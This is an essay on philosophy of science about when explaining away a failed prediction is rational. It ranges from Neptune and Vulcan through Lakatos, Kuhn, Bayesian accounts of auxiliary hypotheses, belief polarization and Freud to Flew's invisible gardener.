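The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice attributed a planet's irregular motion to an unseen body, and was right only once. By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from where Newton's theory placed it, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law of gravity might fail at great distances. Le Verrier, and independently John Couch Adams in England, instead doubted that astronomers had found all the planets, and used the errors to calculate where an unknown planet could be causing them. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune on the first night. It was 52 arcminutes, or less than a degree, from the predicted place. Le Verrier's orbit was less accurate, putting the planet about 36 times as far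 from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is about 30.

Mercury posed a smaller problem. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, but in 1859 Le Verrier calculated that a further 38 arcseconds were unexplained. Later astronomers raised the figure to about 43. Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time a planet or a ring of small bodies between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers came to call the supposed planet Vulcan. At first he favoured the ring, because a single planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during eclipses.

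Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and announced a planet, even though he estimated its mass at only about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain the discrepancy. Two American astronomers reported seeing Vulcan during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm their sightings. Photographs from eclipses in the early twentieth century showed no such planet.

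In 1860 an astronomer would have had good reason to expect another success. Newton's theory had an even better record than in 1846, because it now included the discovery of Neptune. Popper's rule would have allowed both rescues, because both were testable: astronomers knew what to look for and roughly where. Nobody had seen a planet of the necessary size near the Sun, which was some evidence against Vulcan, but the Sun's glare makes nearby objects hard to see, and a ring of small bodies would have been even harder. An astronomer could have been more cautious about Vulcan than about Neptune, but could not have known that the search for Vulcan would fail.

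By 1900 the failed searches were a strong reason to doubt that Vulcan existed, but a much weaker reason to doubt Newton's law of gravity, since faint dust near the Sun might still have explained Mercury's motion. Changing the law did not look obviously better. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the discrepancy in Mercury's motion would disappear if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury, and it later turned out to conflict with the Moon's motion.

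General relativity solved the problem in 1915. It implies that a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis and e its eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds. Physicists had measured all of these quantities for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. Gillies gives the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 1898 value for the discrepancy as 41.24 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 2.09, which agrees with Einstein's result. Le Verrier had been right to change an auxiliary hypothesis in the case of Uranus, but in Mercury's case the fault lay in Newton's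 theory itself.

### Lakatos's standard

Lakatos thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory during the decades when they could not explain Mercury's orbit. He needed a standard that would allow this without allowing scientists to keep any theory regardless of the evidence. He proposed judging research programmes, each a series of theories that share some central claims, instead of judging each theory separately.

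The central claims are the programme's "hard core". In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds them, on matters such as the number and masses of the planets and the behaviour of telescopes. When a prediction fails, scientists working in the programme change the belt and leave the core alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that the core usually has no observable consequences without the belt, so scientists can test it only through the series of theories they build around it.

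A good programme also includes what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed Sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, treated them as spheres instead of points, and finally let them pull on one another. He knew the early models were false, and he made most of these changes because his theory required them, not because observations had contradicted the models.

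Lakatos then defined progress for a series of theories. Each new theory changes the previous one's auxiliary hypotheses, or reinterprets some of its terms, to deal with an anomaly, and keeps whatever had not been refuted.

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible according to its predecessor.
- It is empirically progressive if some of these new predictions also turn out to be true.
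- It is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating otherwise.

Lakatos relaxed the second condition for a whole research programme. Every change must still add new testable content, but the new predictions need to succeed only "every now and then". The proposal of Neptune met both conditions. The proposal of Vulcan added testable content but its prediction failed, and one such failure did not make Newton's programme degenerate.

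Lakatos illustrated this with an invented story. A planet strays from its calculated path, and a Newtonian physicist blames an unknown planet. When a new telescope fails to find it, he says a cloud of dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no magnetic field. Each excuse can be tested, so the series is theoretically progressive. Lakatos later described it as a series in which every prediction is "in the end verified", but in the original story the physicist discovers nothing, and the second condition is meant to rule out such a series.

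He also changed the meaning of falsification. On his definition, scientists have falsified a theory only when they have another that explains its successes, predicts novel facts and has had some of these predictions confirmed. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory," he wrote. General relativity reproduced Newton's successes, explained Mercury and correctly predicted the bending of starlight, so Mercury's motion counted as a refutation of Newton only in retrospect. (Lakatos counted facts that people already knew as "predictions" if the old theory made them improbable. Later philosophers proposed other definitions of novelty.)

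A defender can still meet these conditions, like Popper's rule, by attaching an unrelated prediction to the theory. Lakatos therefore required changes to follow from the programme's positive heuristic. He admitted that this brings back something like Duhem's appeal to simplicity, so his standard still requires judgement.

Lakatos thought Marxism and Freud's psychoanalysis failed because their defenders always devised new auxiliary hypotheses after the event and never anticipated anything. "What novel fact has Marxism predicted since, say, 1917?" he asked. This is a better question than whether Marxists have ever made excuses, since Newton's followers made them too, but answering it requires a survey of what Marxists actually predicted. Lakatos also conceded that brilliant scholars with enough money might push any "fantastic" programme ahead, so a programme's good record may partly reflect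 its talent and funding. Laudan cites this remark as an example of the exaggerated conclusions people draw from Duhem's point.

### Kuhn on anomalies

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, described much of the same behaviour in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but without Lakatos's rule. He held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a shared framework, or paradigm, and use it to solve puzzles. They treat a failed prediction as one more puzzle, and if they cannot solve it, they usually doubt their own skill before they doubt the paradigm. Anomalies exist at every stage, so a single one is no reason for alarm. Sometimes scientists fail to resolve important anomalies for so long that they lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis, but even then they keep it until they have another to replace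 it.

This describes fairly well how astronomers treated Mercury. Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists keep theories despite anomalies and need an alternative before they abandon them. They disagreed about whether any standard shows when keeping a theory has become unreasonable. In a passage that Laudan quotes, Kuhn denied that historians could identify any moment when opposition to a new paradigm became "illogical or unscientific". Lakatos replied that this turned scientific revolutions into a matter of "mob psychology". Kuhn rejected the charge. He thought that scientists share values such as accuracy, scope and fruitfulness, which guide their choice of theory without dictating it.

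The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in another chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's book, doubted that normal science had ever existed as Kuhn described it. He pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists worked with three conflicting frameworks: mechanics, a theory of heat that did not assume atoms, and electromagnetism. Special relativity arose from the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism. The history of Mercury supports Feyerabend on this point, because the theory that explained its orbit grew out of special relativity and not out of a crisis among astronomers over Vulcan.

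### How long may a programme fail?

Feyerabend also objected that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit. Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme sometimes recovers. But if its defenders may wait for a recovery, they may always wait a little longer, and the standard then forbids nothing. Yet any particular time limit would be arbitrary.

The history of astronomy shows how hard it would be to choose a time limit. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Under a rule that gave them even two centuries to explain an anomaly, they would have rejected a correct theory. The example is not entirely fair to Lakatos, because his standard also counts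 a theory's successes, and the idea that the Earth moves had many during that time. But it still shows that the age of an anomaly is a poor guide to whether a theory should be rejected.

Lakatos replied in 1971 that his standard is for judging a programme's record and does not require anyone to abandon the programme. A scientist may rationally keep working on a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he admits that its record is poor and that he is taking a risk. This was a retreat from Lakatos's 1970 position that rejecting a programme means deciding "to cease working on it", and that a successful rival is an objective reason to reject it.

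The reply meets part of the objection, because the standard does forbid misdescribing the record, and many defenders of failing theories do that. But it does not tell a scientist when to stop, and Lakatos gave up trying to. He did suggest that journals could refuse to publish work on degenerating programmes and that foundations could refuse to fund it. Editors and foundations would then have to decide when a record has become bad enough, so they would face Feyerabend's question too. An astronomer still looking for Vulcan in 1890 broke no rule of Lakatos's if he acknowledged that thirty years of searching had failed to establish that the planet existed, but someone else still had to decide whether to lend him a telescope.

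## When explaining away a failure is rational: the Bayesian account

Lakatos could not say how many failures a programme may survive before its defenders should give it up. Bayesian philosophers ask instead how far confidence in a theory should fall each time its defenders save it by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis. The size of the fall depends largely on how much they trusted that hypothesis beforehand. A single rescue may be reasonable, but it should usually lower confidence in the theory somewhat, and after a long series of rescues there may be little confidence left.

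### What each failure costs

If a core hypothesis h and an auxiliary hypothesis a together predict a result, but scientists observe something else, d, then h and a are not both true. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how learning this alone should change the probability of h. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) uses Strevens's result to explain why it is so hard to talk people out of their beliefs.

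Before the observation, h and a might both have been true, with probability P(h)P(a | h), where P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the core hypothesis is true. The observation eliminates this case. The remaining cases had a total probability of 1 − P(a | h)P(h), and they now share all the probability in the same proportions as before. The part in which h is true and a is false had probability P(h)(1 − P(a | h)). Dividing this part by the total gives Strevens's formula:

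P(h | d) = P(h)(1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h)P(h))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false. The observation eliminates none of the cases in which h is false, so they keep their old probability, 1 − P(h), divided by the same total. The total cancels out, which leaves:

new odds of h = old odds of h × (1 − P(a | h))

Suppose a scientist gives h a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and thinks the auxiliary is as likely to be true as false. One failed prediction halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.82. If she then adopts a new auxiliary that she trusts just as much, and the new prediction also fails, the odds halve again. The table shows how the probability of h falls for three levels of trust in the auxiliaries.

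| Failed predictions | P(a given h) = 0.1 | P(a given h) = 0.5 | P(a given h) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

In the middle column, the scientist is right to keep h after the first failure and blame the auxiliary. After the fourth, she should think h is probably false, even though the fourth rescue was no worse than the first. If she was 90 percent sure of the auxiliary, a single failure lowers the probability of h below one half, and she has no more reason to blame the auxiliary than h because she trusted them equally.

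### When the alternatives are not equal

The formula rests on a strong assumption. Gershman gives d a probability of 0 if h and a are both true, and a probability of 1 in every other case. Every rival theory must then predict d with certainty, and so must h when combined with any other auxiliary. Taken literally, this has the absurd consequence that a successful prediction would have proved h, since no alternative would have allowed it. It is enough for all these alternatives to make d equally probable, because the common factor then cancels.

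The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. The general rule shows what it leaves out:

new odds of h = old odds of h × (1 − P(a | h)) × P(d | h and not a) / P(d | not h)

Strevens in effect sets the last fraction to 1. Suppose instead that rival theories made d ten times as probable as h does with its other auxiliaries. With P(h) = 0.9 and P(a | h) = 0.5, the first failure lowers the probability of h to 0.31 instead of 0.82. If h with its other auxiliaries made d ten times as probable as the rivals do, the probability of h would rise to 0.98. A failed prediction can therefore support a theory if the failure has the pattern that the theory would predict from some other cause, as the errors in Uranus's orbit did.

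An older example, from Jon Dorling (1979), doesn't need Strevens's assumption. Mayo (1996) sets out the numbers in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to calculate a gradual acceleration in the Moon's motion, and the observed value disagreed. Their auxiliary hypothesis was that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. He assumed that the observed value was 50 times as probable if tidal friction mattered as if it were negligible and Newton were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the auxiliary's probability then falls from 0.6 to 0.003, while that of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897.

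Strevens's formula would have lowered the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78. The probability stays higher in Dorling's calculation because he assumed that no plausible rival could explain the Moon's acceleration without tidal friction. Whether it is rational to explain away a failure therefore depends partly on what other theories are available, as Lakatos and Kuhn both thought.

### Resistance without wishful thinking

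Gershman argues that resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists often explain as motivated reasoning (believing what one wants to believe), can also come from rational inference. The person must start with a strong prior belief in the core hypothesis. Their theory must also be sparse, meaning that only a few auxiliary hypotheses have much probability, and nearly deterministic, meaning that each of these predicts definite results. When a prediction fails, the person discards the auxiliaries that don't fit, and those that survive explain the failure almost perfectly. Although these explanations may look like excuses, the person has reached them by eliminating the alternatives.

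Gershman cites evidence that people do think this way. When Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro asked participants to think of concepts that apply to numbers up to 1,000, such as "prime numbers", 83 percent of the concepts applied to a fifth of the numbers or fewer. Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time. The children inferred that something hidden was blocking it, instead of attributing the failures to chance.

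Gershman claims only that people will resist contrary evidence if they reason by Bayes' rule and hold theories of this kind. He grants that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings. An experiment he ran with Hayley Dorfman and others helps separate the two explanations. Participants chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. The experimenters told some participants that a tycoon would sometimes replace the contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks, but never said when this happened. Rocks are better evidence about a mine when the tycoon is the one interfering, because he never leaves any. Participants did learn more from bad results with the tycoon than with the bandit, which a simple wish for good news would not explain. But overall they also learned more from good results than from bad ones, so wishful thinking may have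 played some part.

People readily produce auxiliary hypotheses. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 participants three short reports that later facts contradicted. One was a psychologist's sketch of a student called Tom W., who liked order and had little sympathy for other people. Participants knew that the sketch was based on tests of uncertain validity. They then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children, and explained the discrepancy in their own words. Only 8 percent questioned the sketch. Three quarters reconciled it with the facts by inventing an explanation, for example that Tom had had trouble growing up and wanted to help others. Across all three reports, 52 percent of the explanations were auxiliary hypotheses and 37 percent questioned the original report.

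In a second experiment, 29 participants read pairs of conflicting reports with clear signs of how far to trust each source, so they could have dismissed one report. They still invented auxiliary hypotheses in 27 percent of cases. The sample was small. An invented explanation also isn't necessarily bad, since a cold and orderly student may really choose to teach. The experiments support Gershman's view that people readily come up with auxiliary hypotheses, but they don't show whether people overestimate how probable these hypotheses are.

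Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that people often respond to evidence in ways no Bayesian would, and that their minds work more like a "psychological immune system" that protects existing beliefs. In experiments he cites, Craig Anderson and colleagues led participants to form a theory about whether risk-takers make better or worse firefighters. Many participants kept believing the theory after learning that the evidence for it was fictitious. A Bayesian can reply that, while explaining the evidence, participants had thought of reasons for the theory that seemed plausible even without that evidence. Mandelbaum considers it a more serious problem that people sometimes become more confident in a belief after receiving evidence against it.

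### Two readers of the same studies

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this subject. They recruited people who favoured or opposed the death penalty and gave them two invented studies to read, one finding that the penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Afterwards, the supporters were more convinced that it deters crime, and the opponents were more convinced that it doesn't. Many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality, since both groups had seen the same evidence.

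*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that Bayesian reasoners can diverge in the same way if they suspect researchers of bias. Suppose an honest study reaches the right conclusion 80 percent of the time, while a biased one reports what its researchers wanted, whatever the truth is. A supporter who gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 trusts the study that found it and thinks the other one is biased. The trusted study multiplies her odds by 4 and the other leaves them unchanged, so she moves from 0.8 to about 0.94. An opponent who starts at 0.2 and makes the opposite judgement about bias moves to about 0.06.

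The readers in this example disagree about who is biased as well as about the death penalty. If they disagreed only about the death penalty, and agreed on how probable the two studies were with and without deterrence, the studies would move both of them in the same direction. The explanation therefore depends on their disagreement about bias, and they may have no good reason for their views about that. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009), reports simulations in which divergence was relatively common in the kinds of model it considered. This makes it plausible that Lord's participants were rational. To establish that they were, a researcher would have to measure participants' beliefs about bias before they read the studies.

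### Why a theory cannot gain from every result

However suspicious people are, Bayes' rule forbids them to expect support from both a result and its opposite. The example of the face-down card illustrated this, and the general proof is short. Let e be any result that might or might not occur. Either h is true and e occurs, or h is true and e does not occur, so

P(h) = P(h and e) + P(h and not-e)

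By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(h) = P(h | e)P(e) + P(h | not-e)P(not-e)

The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so it cannot be smaller than both. If e would raise the probability of h, then not-e must lower it, provided that both results are possible. This is known as the conservation of expected evidence.

Popper's Marxist, who found confirmation in every newspaper, broke this rule. If he knew that tomorrow's paper would strengthen his belief whatever it contained, he should already have held that belief more strongly. He could consistently expect most newspapers to support the theory a little, but only if some possible newspaper would count against it.

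The same equation fixes the size of the loss. Suppose a researcher gives her theory a probability of 0.70, thinks an experiment has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and says that success would raise the theory's probability to 0.75. Then failure must lower it to 0.50, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. She can't say after a failure that the experiment hardly tested the theory unless she also accepts that success would have raised its probability by much less than 0.05. The drop after failure could be smaller than the rise after success only if she had thought success less likely than failure.

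*No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), a paper on tests of consciousness theories, applies this argument to the core of a theory. If a successful experiment would support the core, some other possible result must count against it. The paper considers the objection that a rational scientist may blame a failed experiment almost entirely on a fragile auxiliary assumption. It accepts that the core may lose far less credibility than the auxiliary, but rejects the idea that the core can gain credibility from success without risking any.

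The equation applies to what a person expects before seeing the result. Someone can still decide afterwards that the theory had predicted the result all along, which is why it matters to record predictions in advance. The equation also implies that people who follow Bayes' rule cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move on average, which is called the martingale property. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that political beliefs often violate this property, because people sort themselves into like-minded groups and their opinions then drift in a predictable direction. Models like Jern's can explain why two people diverge after reading the same studies, but not why someone could have predicted her own drift. Dorst concludes that defending such people as rational requires something other than the standard Bayesian account, not that they are irrational.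 Researchers have since used the martingale property to test language models, with a measure called the Martingale Score.

### The price of an adjustable excuse

Strevens's formula is too favorable to a theory whose defenders choose the new auxiliary after seeing the result. Suppose that h could be combined with any of ten equally probable auxiliaries, and that each predicts a different result with certainty. Whatever happens, one of them will fit perfectly, and a defender can then say that h and this auxiliary implied the result. But beforehand, the probability of that result given h was only one tenth. If a rival theory predicted the result with certainty, its probability relative to h rises tenfold.

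Gershman's theory has this difficulty too. He argues that, with a sparse prior, h combined with the remaining auxiliaries gives the observed result a probability close to 1, because only auxiliaries that fit keep any weight. But he is using the weights after the observation, and Bayes' rule requires the weights before it. Sparse and deterministic theories make it easy to find an auxiliary that fits, but they protect the core hypothesis less than Gershman suggests, unless rival hypotheses are just as adaptable.

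When an auxiliary contains a quantity that can take any value, such as the mass of a hidden planet, the same idea requires an integral. The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability it gives to the data D, averaged over all the values of its adjustable quantity θ:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The weights p(θ | M) are the prior probabilities of the different values. If only a narrow range of values fits the data, most of the weight falls on values that fit badly, and the marginal likelihood is low. In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) proposes that falsification amounts to eliminating a theory when its marginal likelihood is vanishingly small compared with a rival's. A finely tuned rescue brings a theory closer to elimination.

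Costa's main example is the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion, which he takes as 43 arcseconds per century with an uncertainty of 0.5. On Newton's theory, unseen matter near the Sun might cause it. Costa gives the size of this effect a probability distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds. Averaged over all the possible sizes, Newton's theory gives the observed value a probability density of about 0.002 per arcsecond. General relativity, which has nothing to adjust, gives about 0.8. A Newtonian who set the effect at exactly 43 would match the data just as well, so the 400-fold difference comes entirely from leaving the effect free to vary.

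Costa then adds the failed searches for Vulcan, treating them as if astronomers had measured the effect of the unseen matter and found zero, with an uncertainty of 5 arcseconds. This brings the Newtonian figure down to about 10⁻¹⁸ and puts general relativity ahead by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The size of that factor is unreliable because it depends heavily on the assumed 5 arcseconds. Astronomers had not measured the effect directly, and faint dust was harder to exclude than a planet. If the uncertainty was 20 arcseconds, the factor is only about 2,900. That is still strong evidence for general relativity, but a sufficiently convinced Newtonian could have resisted it for a while.

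### Who chooses the priors?

All these calculations need starting probabilities, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem fails for this reason. She calls Dorling's example a "homework problem", in which the student already knows the answer and has to find probabilities that produce it. If the theory and the auxiliary swap numbers, the auxiliary remains probable and the theory's probability falls to 0.003. Dorling's prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory also leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody had thought of yet, such as general relativity.

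Mayo also objects to the step from 0.6 to 0.003. The Moon's motion alone might show that astronomers could not yet blame Newton's theory, but Dorling's result makes it nearly certain that tidal friction was responsible. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997), she argues that scientists reject such an explanation until it has positive evidence of its own. She thinks they should test the auxiliary severely, with a test it would probably have failed if it were false, and should not let their opinion of the main theory affect the result.

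She is right that Bayes' rule cannot show which starting probabilities are justified, so it cannot settle by itself whether the theory or the auxiliary is at fault. But a Bayesian has just as much reason to measure tidal friction independently, since the result would change the probability of the auxiliary. The calculation also helps a critic by showing what a defender has to believe for a rescue to be reasonable.

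The remaining worry is that a Bayesian can make any stubbornness look rational by choosing suitable priors. Someone who gives h a probability of exactly 1 will never change her mind. A lower prior protects h less. If she starts at odds of a million to one in favour of h and gives each auxiliary a probability of 0.5, twenty failures bring h below one half by Strevens's formula. But she can also trust each new auxiliary less than the last. If she gives the first a probability of 0.1, the next 0.01, the next 0.001 and so on, a theory that starts at 0.9 never falls below about 0.89, however many predictions fail. To be consistent, she has to admit before each test that she has almost no confidence in the prediction. If she sounded confident beforehand and claims afterwards that she never trusted the auxiliary, she has changed her probabilities to suit the result.

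Bayesians sometimes reply that enough evidence will outweigh any difference in priors, but *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that priors still matter with any realistic amount of data. A similar problem arises in psycholinguistics. According to surprisal theory, words are harder to process the less a reader expects them. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that the theory is empty if researchers may infer readers' expectations from the difficulties they want to explain. It becomes testable if those expectations have to match the statistics of the language, subject to limits on memory and attention. But it is empty again if researchers can choose those limits after seeing the results.

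Gershman accepts that psychologists can abuse Bayesian models in this way. He answers that the models predict how beliefs should change, not which beliefs people should have. If an experimenter measures or imposes a person's prior and likelihoods before showing the evidence, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior, and any other answer counts against the model. In experiments of this kind, people typically use both the prior and the evidence but give too much weight to one or the other. When Gershman published his theory in 2018, nobody had run a systematic test of this kind on auxiliary hypotheses.

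## Theories that count contrary evidence in their favour

The people who read about Tom W. had to invent their own explanations for the facts that contradicted his sketch. Some belief systems supply such explanations in advance. Freud's theory of repression lets a psychoanalyst explain why critics object to psychoanalysis, and someone who consults a traditional oracle may already know half a dozen reasons why it sometimes contradicts itself. These believers can explain a failed prediction without changing any assumption, so rules about changing assumptions are of little use against them.

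### Excuses added later and defences built in

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, distinguishes immunising strategies from epistemic defence mechanisms, following his work with the philosopher Johan Braeckman. Both shield a belief system from evidence or criticism, but a strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the system, while a mechanism is part of the system's structure. Astrologers who word their forecasts vaguely are using a strategy, because nothing in astrology requires vagueness. Psychoanalysts who attribute criticism to repression are using a mechanism, because that explanation follows from Freud's theory. Boudry and Braeckman found five types of defence, most of which can take either form.

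| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Shifting the meaning of a claim | Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74, so Jehovah's Witnesses held that he had returned as an invisible spirit |
| Inferring an invisible cause only from its effects | A water diviner did not count his failures, because his powers "aren't working at that time" |
| Suspecting a conspiracy | A writer on alien abductions explained the weak evidence by saying that aliens cloud witnesses' memories |
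| Changing the rules of the debate | Homeopaths reject controlled trials because each patient is unique |
| Invoking a hidden escape clause | Parapsychologists blame a failed telepathy experiment on the presence of sceptics |

When someone adds an excuse to a theory after it fails, a critic can expose the excuse by comparing the theory before and after and asking what reason there was for the change. If the defence was part of the theory from the start, there is no change to question, and the defender can truthfully reply that the theory led him to expect the awkward observation. A critic who rejects the defence is rejecting part of the theory, and the defender can fairly ask for evidence that this part is false. But the defender can use the same defence to explain away much of the evidence that the critic might offer.

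Disagreement with a claim is sometimes evidence for it. After a stroke, some patients who cannot move one arm sincerely deny that anything is wrong with it, a condition called anosognosia. A neurologist who diagnoses it expects the patient to disagree, and counts the disagreement as a symptom. But she can test for the paralysis separately by asking him to lift the arm, and if he lifts it, the diagnosis is wrong. Counting disagreement as support is suspect when nobody can provide a separate check of this kind.

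The two kinds of defence are often hard to tell apart. Many parapsychologists say that psychic powers are elusive by nature and tend to fade when tested. This claim is an excuse if parapsychology is only the claim that such powers exist, and a defence mechanism if elusiveness is part of the theory. Boudry points out that nobody has the authority to decide which it is, and that an excuse can become part of a theory if people repeat it for long enough.

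### Freud on unpleasant dreams and hostile critics

In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Freud (1900) claimed that every dream fulfils a wish, and predicted that this would meet with "the most emphatic contradiction". When faced with unpleasant dreams, he usually answered that the wish lies in hidden thoughts that the dream disguises, but sometimes he answered differently. For example, soon after he explained his theory to a patient, she told him a dream in which she was travelling to spend the summer with her mother-in-law. She had dreaded such a holiday and had just avoided it by renting a house far away. Freud concluded that she wished him to be wrong about dreams, and that her dream had fulfilled this wish.

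Freud gave a similar explanation for a lawyer's dream that he had lost all his cases. The two had been at school together, where Freud was top of the class, and Freud supposed the lawyer still wanted to see him fail. He called such dreams "counter-wish dreams" and traced others to a masochistic wish to suffer. With both explanations available, an analyst could find a wish behind almost any dream, including one that seemed to refute the theory.

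But Freud also said that he could almost count on provoking a counter-wish dream by explaining his theory to a patient for the first time. A researcher could test this claim by collecting dreams from two similar groups and explaining the theory to only one of them. If the wish to refute Freud produces dreams, the informed group should report more dreams of frustrated wishes. If the groups don't differ, that wish probably didn't cause the patient's dream about her mother-in-law. Freud made no such comparison, so he was counting both pleasant and unpleasant dreams in the theory's favour, which the conservation of expected evidence rules out.

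Freud treated his critics in much the same way. In a lecture that Boudry quotes, he argued that everyone who judges psychoanalysis has repressions too, so the theory arouses the same resistance in critics as in patients, and this resistance "finds it easy to disguise itself as an intellectual rejection". This may have been true of some critics. But a critic with a bad motive can still find a real mistake, so pointing out the motive doesn't answer the argument. The criticism also wasn't evidence of repression, because Freud thought that everybody had repressions, which left him no unrepressed people to compare his critics with. He also had no test equivalent to asking the patient to lift the arm.

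### Grünbaum's reply to Popper

Adolf Grünbaum, who had corrected Popper about the contraction hypothesis, thought Popper was wrong about Freud too. In a 1979 article and in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he argued that Freud made claims that evidence could contradict, and that Freud sometimes changed his views when it did. He said a glance at the titles of Freud's works was enough to find examples.

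"A Case of Paranoia Running Counter to the Psycho-Analytic Theory of the Disease" (1915) describes Freud's meeting with a young woman who believed that her male lover was having her secretly photographed. Freud already held that paranoia comes from repressed homosexuality, and inferred that the imagined persecutor must be of the patient's own sex. He acknowledged that he would have to give up the theory or deny that she was paranoid. At a second interview, he learned that she had first suspected an older woman at her workplace, and decided that this woman was the original persecutor. The theory did rule something out, since Freud recognised the conflict, but he kept looking until the conflict disappeared.

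Freud's 1933 lecture "Revision of the Theory of Dreams" discusses soldiers with war neuroses who repeatedly dreamed of the events that had traumatised them. Freud could find no wish in these dreams and accepted them as an exception to his theory that dreams fulfil wishes. He now held that a dream is an *attempt* to fulfil a wish, and that the attempt can fail. He had earlier abandoned his theory that sexual abuse in childhood causes all hysteria. In an 1897 letter he gave several reasons, among them that he could not bring a single analysis to a successful end and that the theory required an implausible number of abusive fathers.

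Grünbaum's most important example concerned treatment. Freud argued in 1917 that an analyst's interpretations resolve a patient's conflicts only if they "tally with what is real in him". If so, lasting cures are evidence that the interpretations are true, and not just the result of suggestion. Grünbaum pointed out that this argument assumes neurotic patients never recover permanently without psychoanalysis. Recoveries under other therapies, or without any treatment, contradict this assumption, and Freud himself later admitted that some patients recover on their own. Grünbaum concluded that psychoanalysis was testable and poorly supported. An analyst's expectations influence what patients say, so without the argument from cures, patients' statements are weak evidence for the theory.

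Boudry agrees that critics should try to separate a theory from the stubbornness of its defenders, but doubts that anyone can do so with psychoanalysis. Freud attributed neurosis to sexual libido, then explained the war neuroses by widening "libido" to include a general self-love. He also supposed that the amount of libido determines who falls ill, but admitted that analysts could infer this amount only after the illness had appeared. Both philosophers are partly right, because they are looking at different claims. If illness is the only measure of libido, no case could contradict the claim that people fall ill when they have too much of it. But a paranoiac whose first persecutor was of the opposite sex would contradict the claim that the first persecutor is always of the same sex, so Popper was too sweeping when he said that the theory excludes no behaviour at all.

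Freud's 1933 revision, which held that dreams are attempts to fulfil wishes, is less impressive than Grünbaum made it sound. Freud accepted a counterexample, as Popper thought scientists should, but his new theory ruled out less than the old one. Any dream that does not fulfil a wish can be classed as a failed attempt to fulfil one, unless the analyst can say in advance which attempts will fail.

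### Flew's gardener

The British philosopher Antony Flew described how a series of such retreats can leave a claim with no content. His paper *Theology and Falsification* (1950) adapts a story by John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers and weeds grow. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and makes no sound. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

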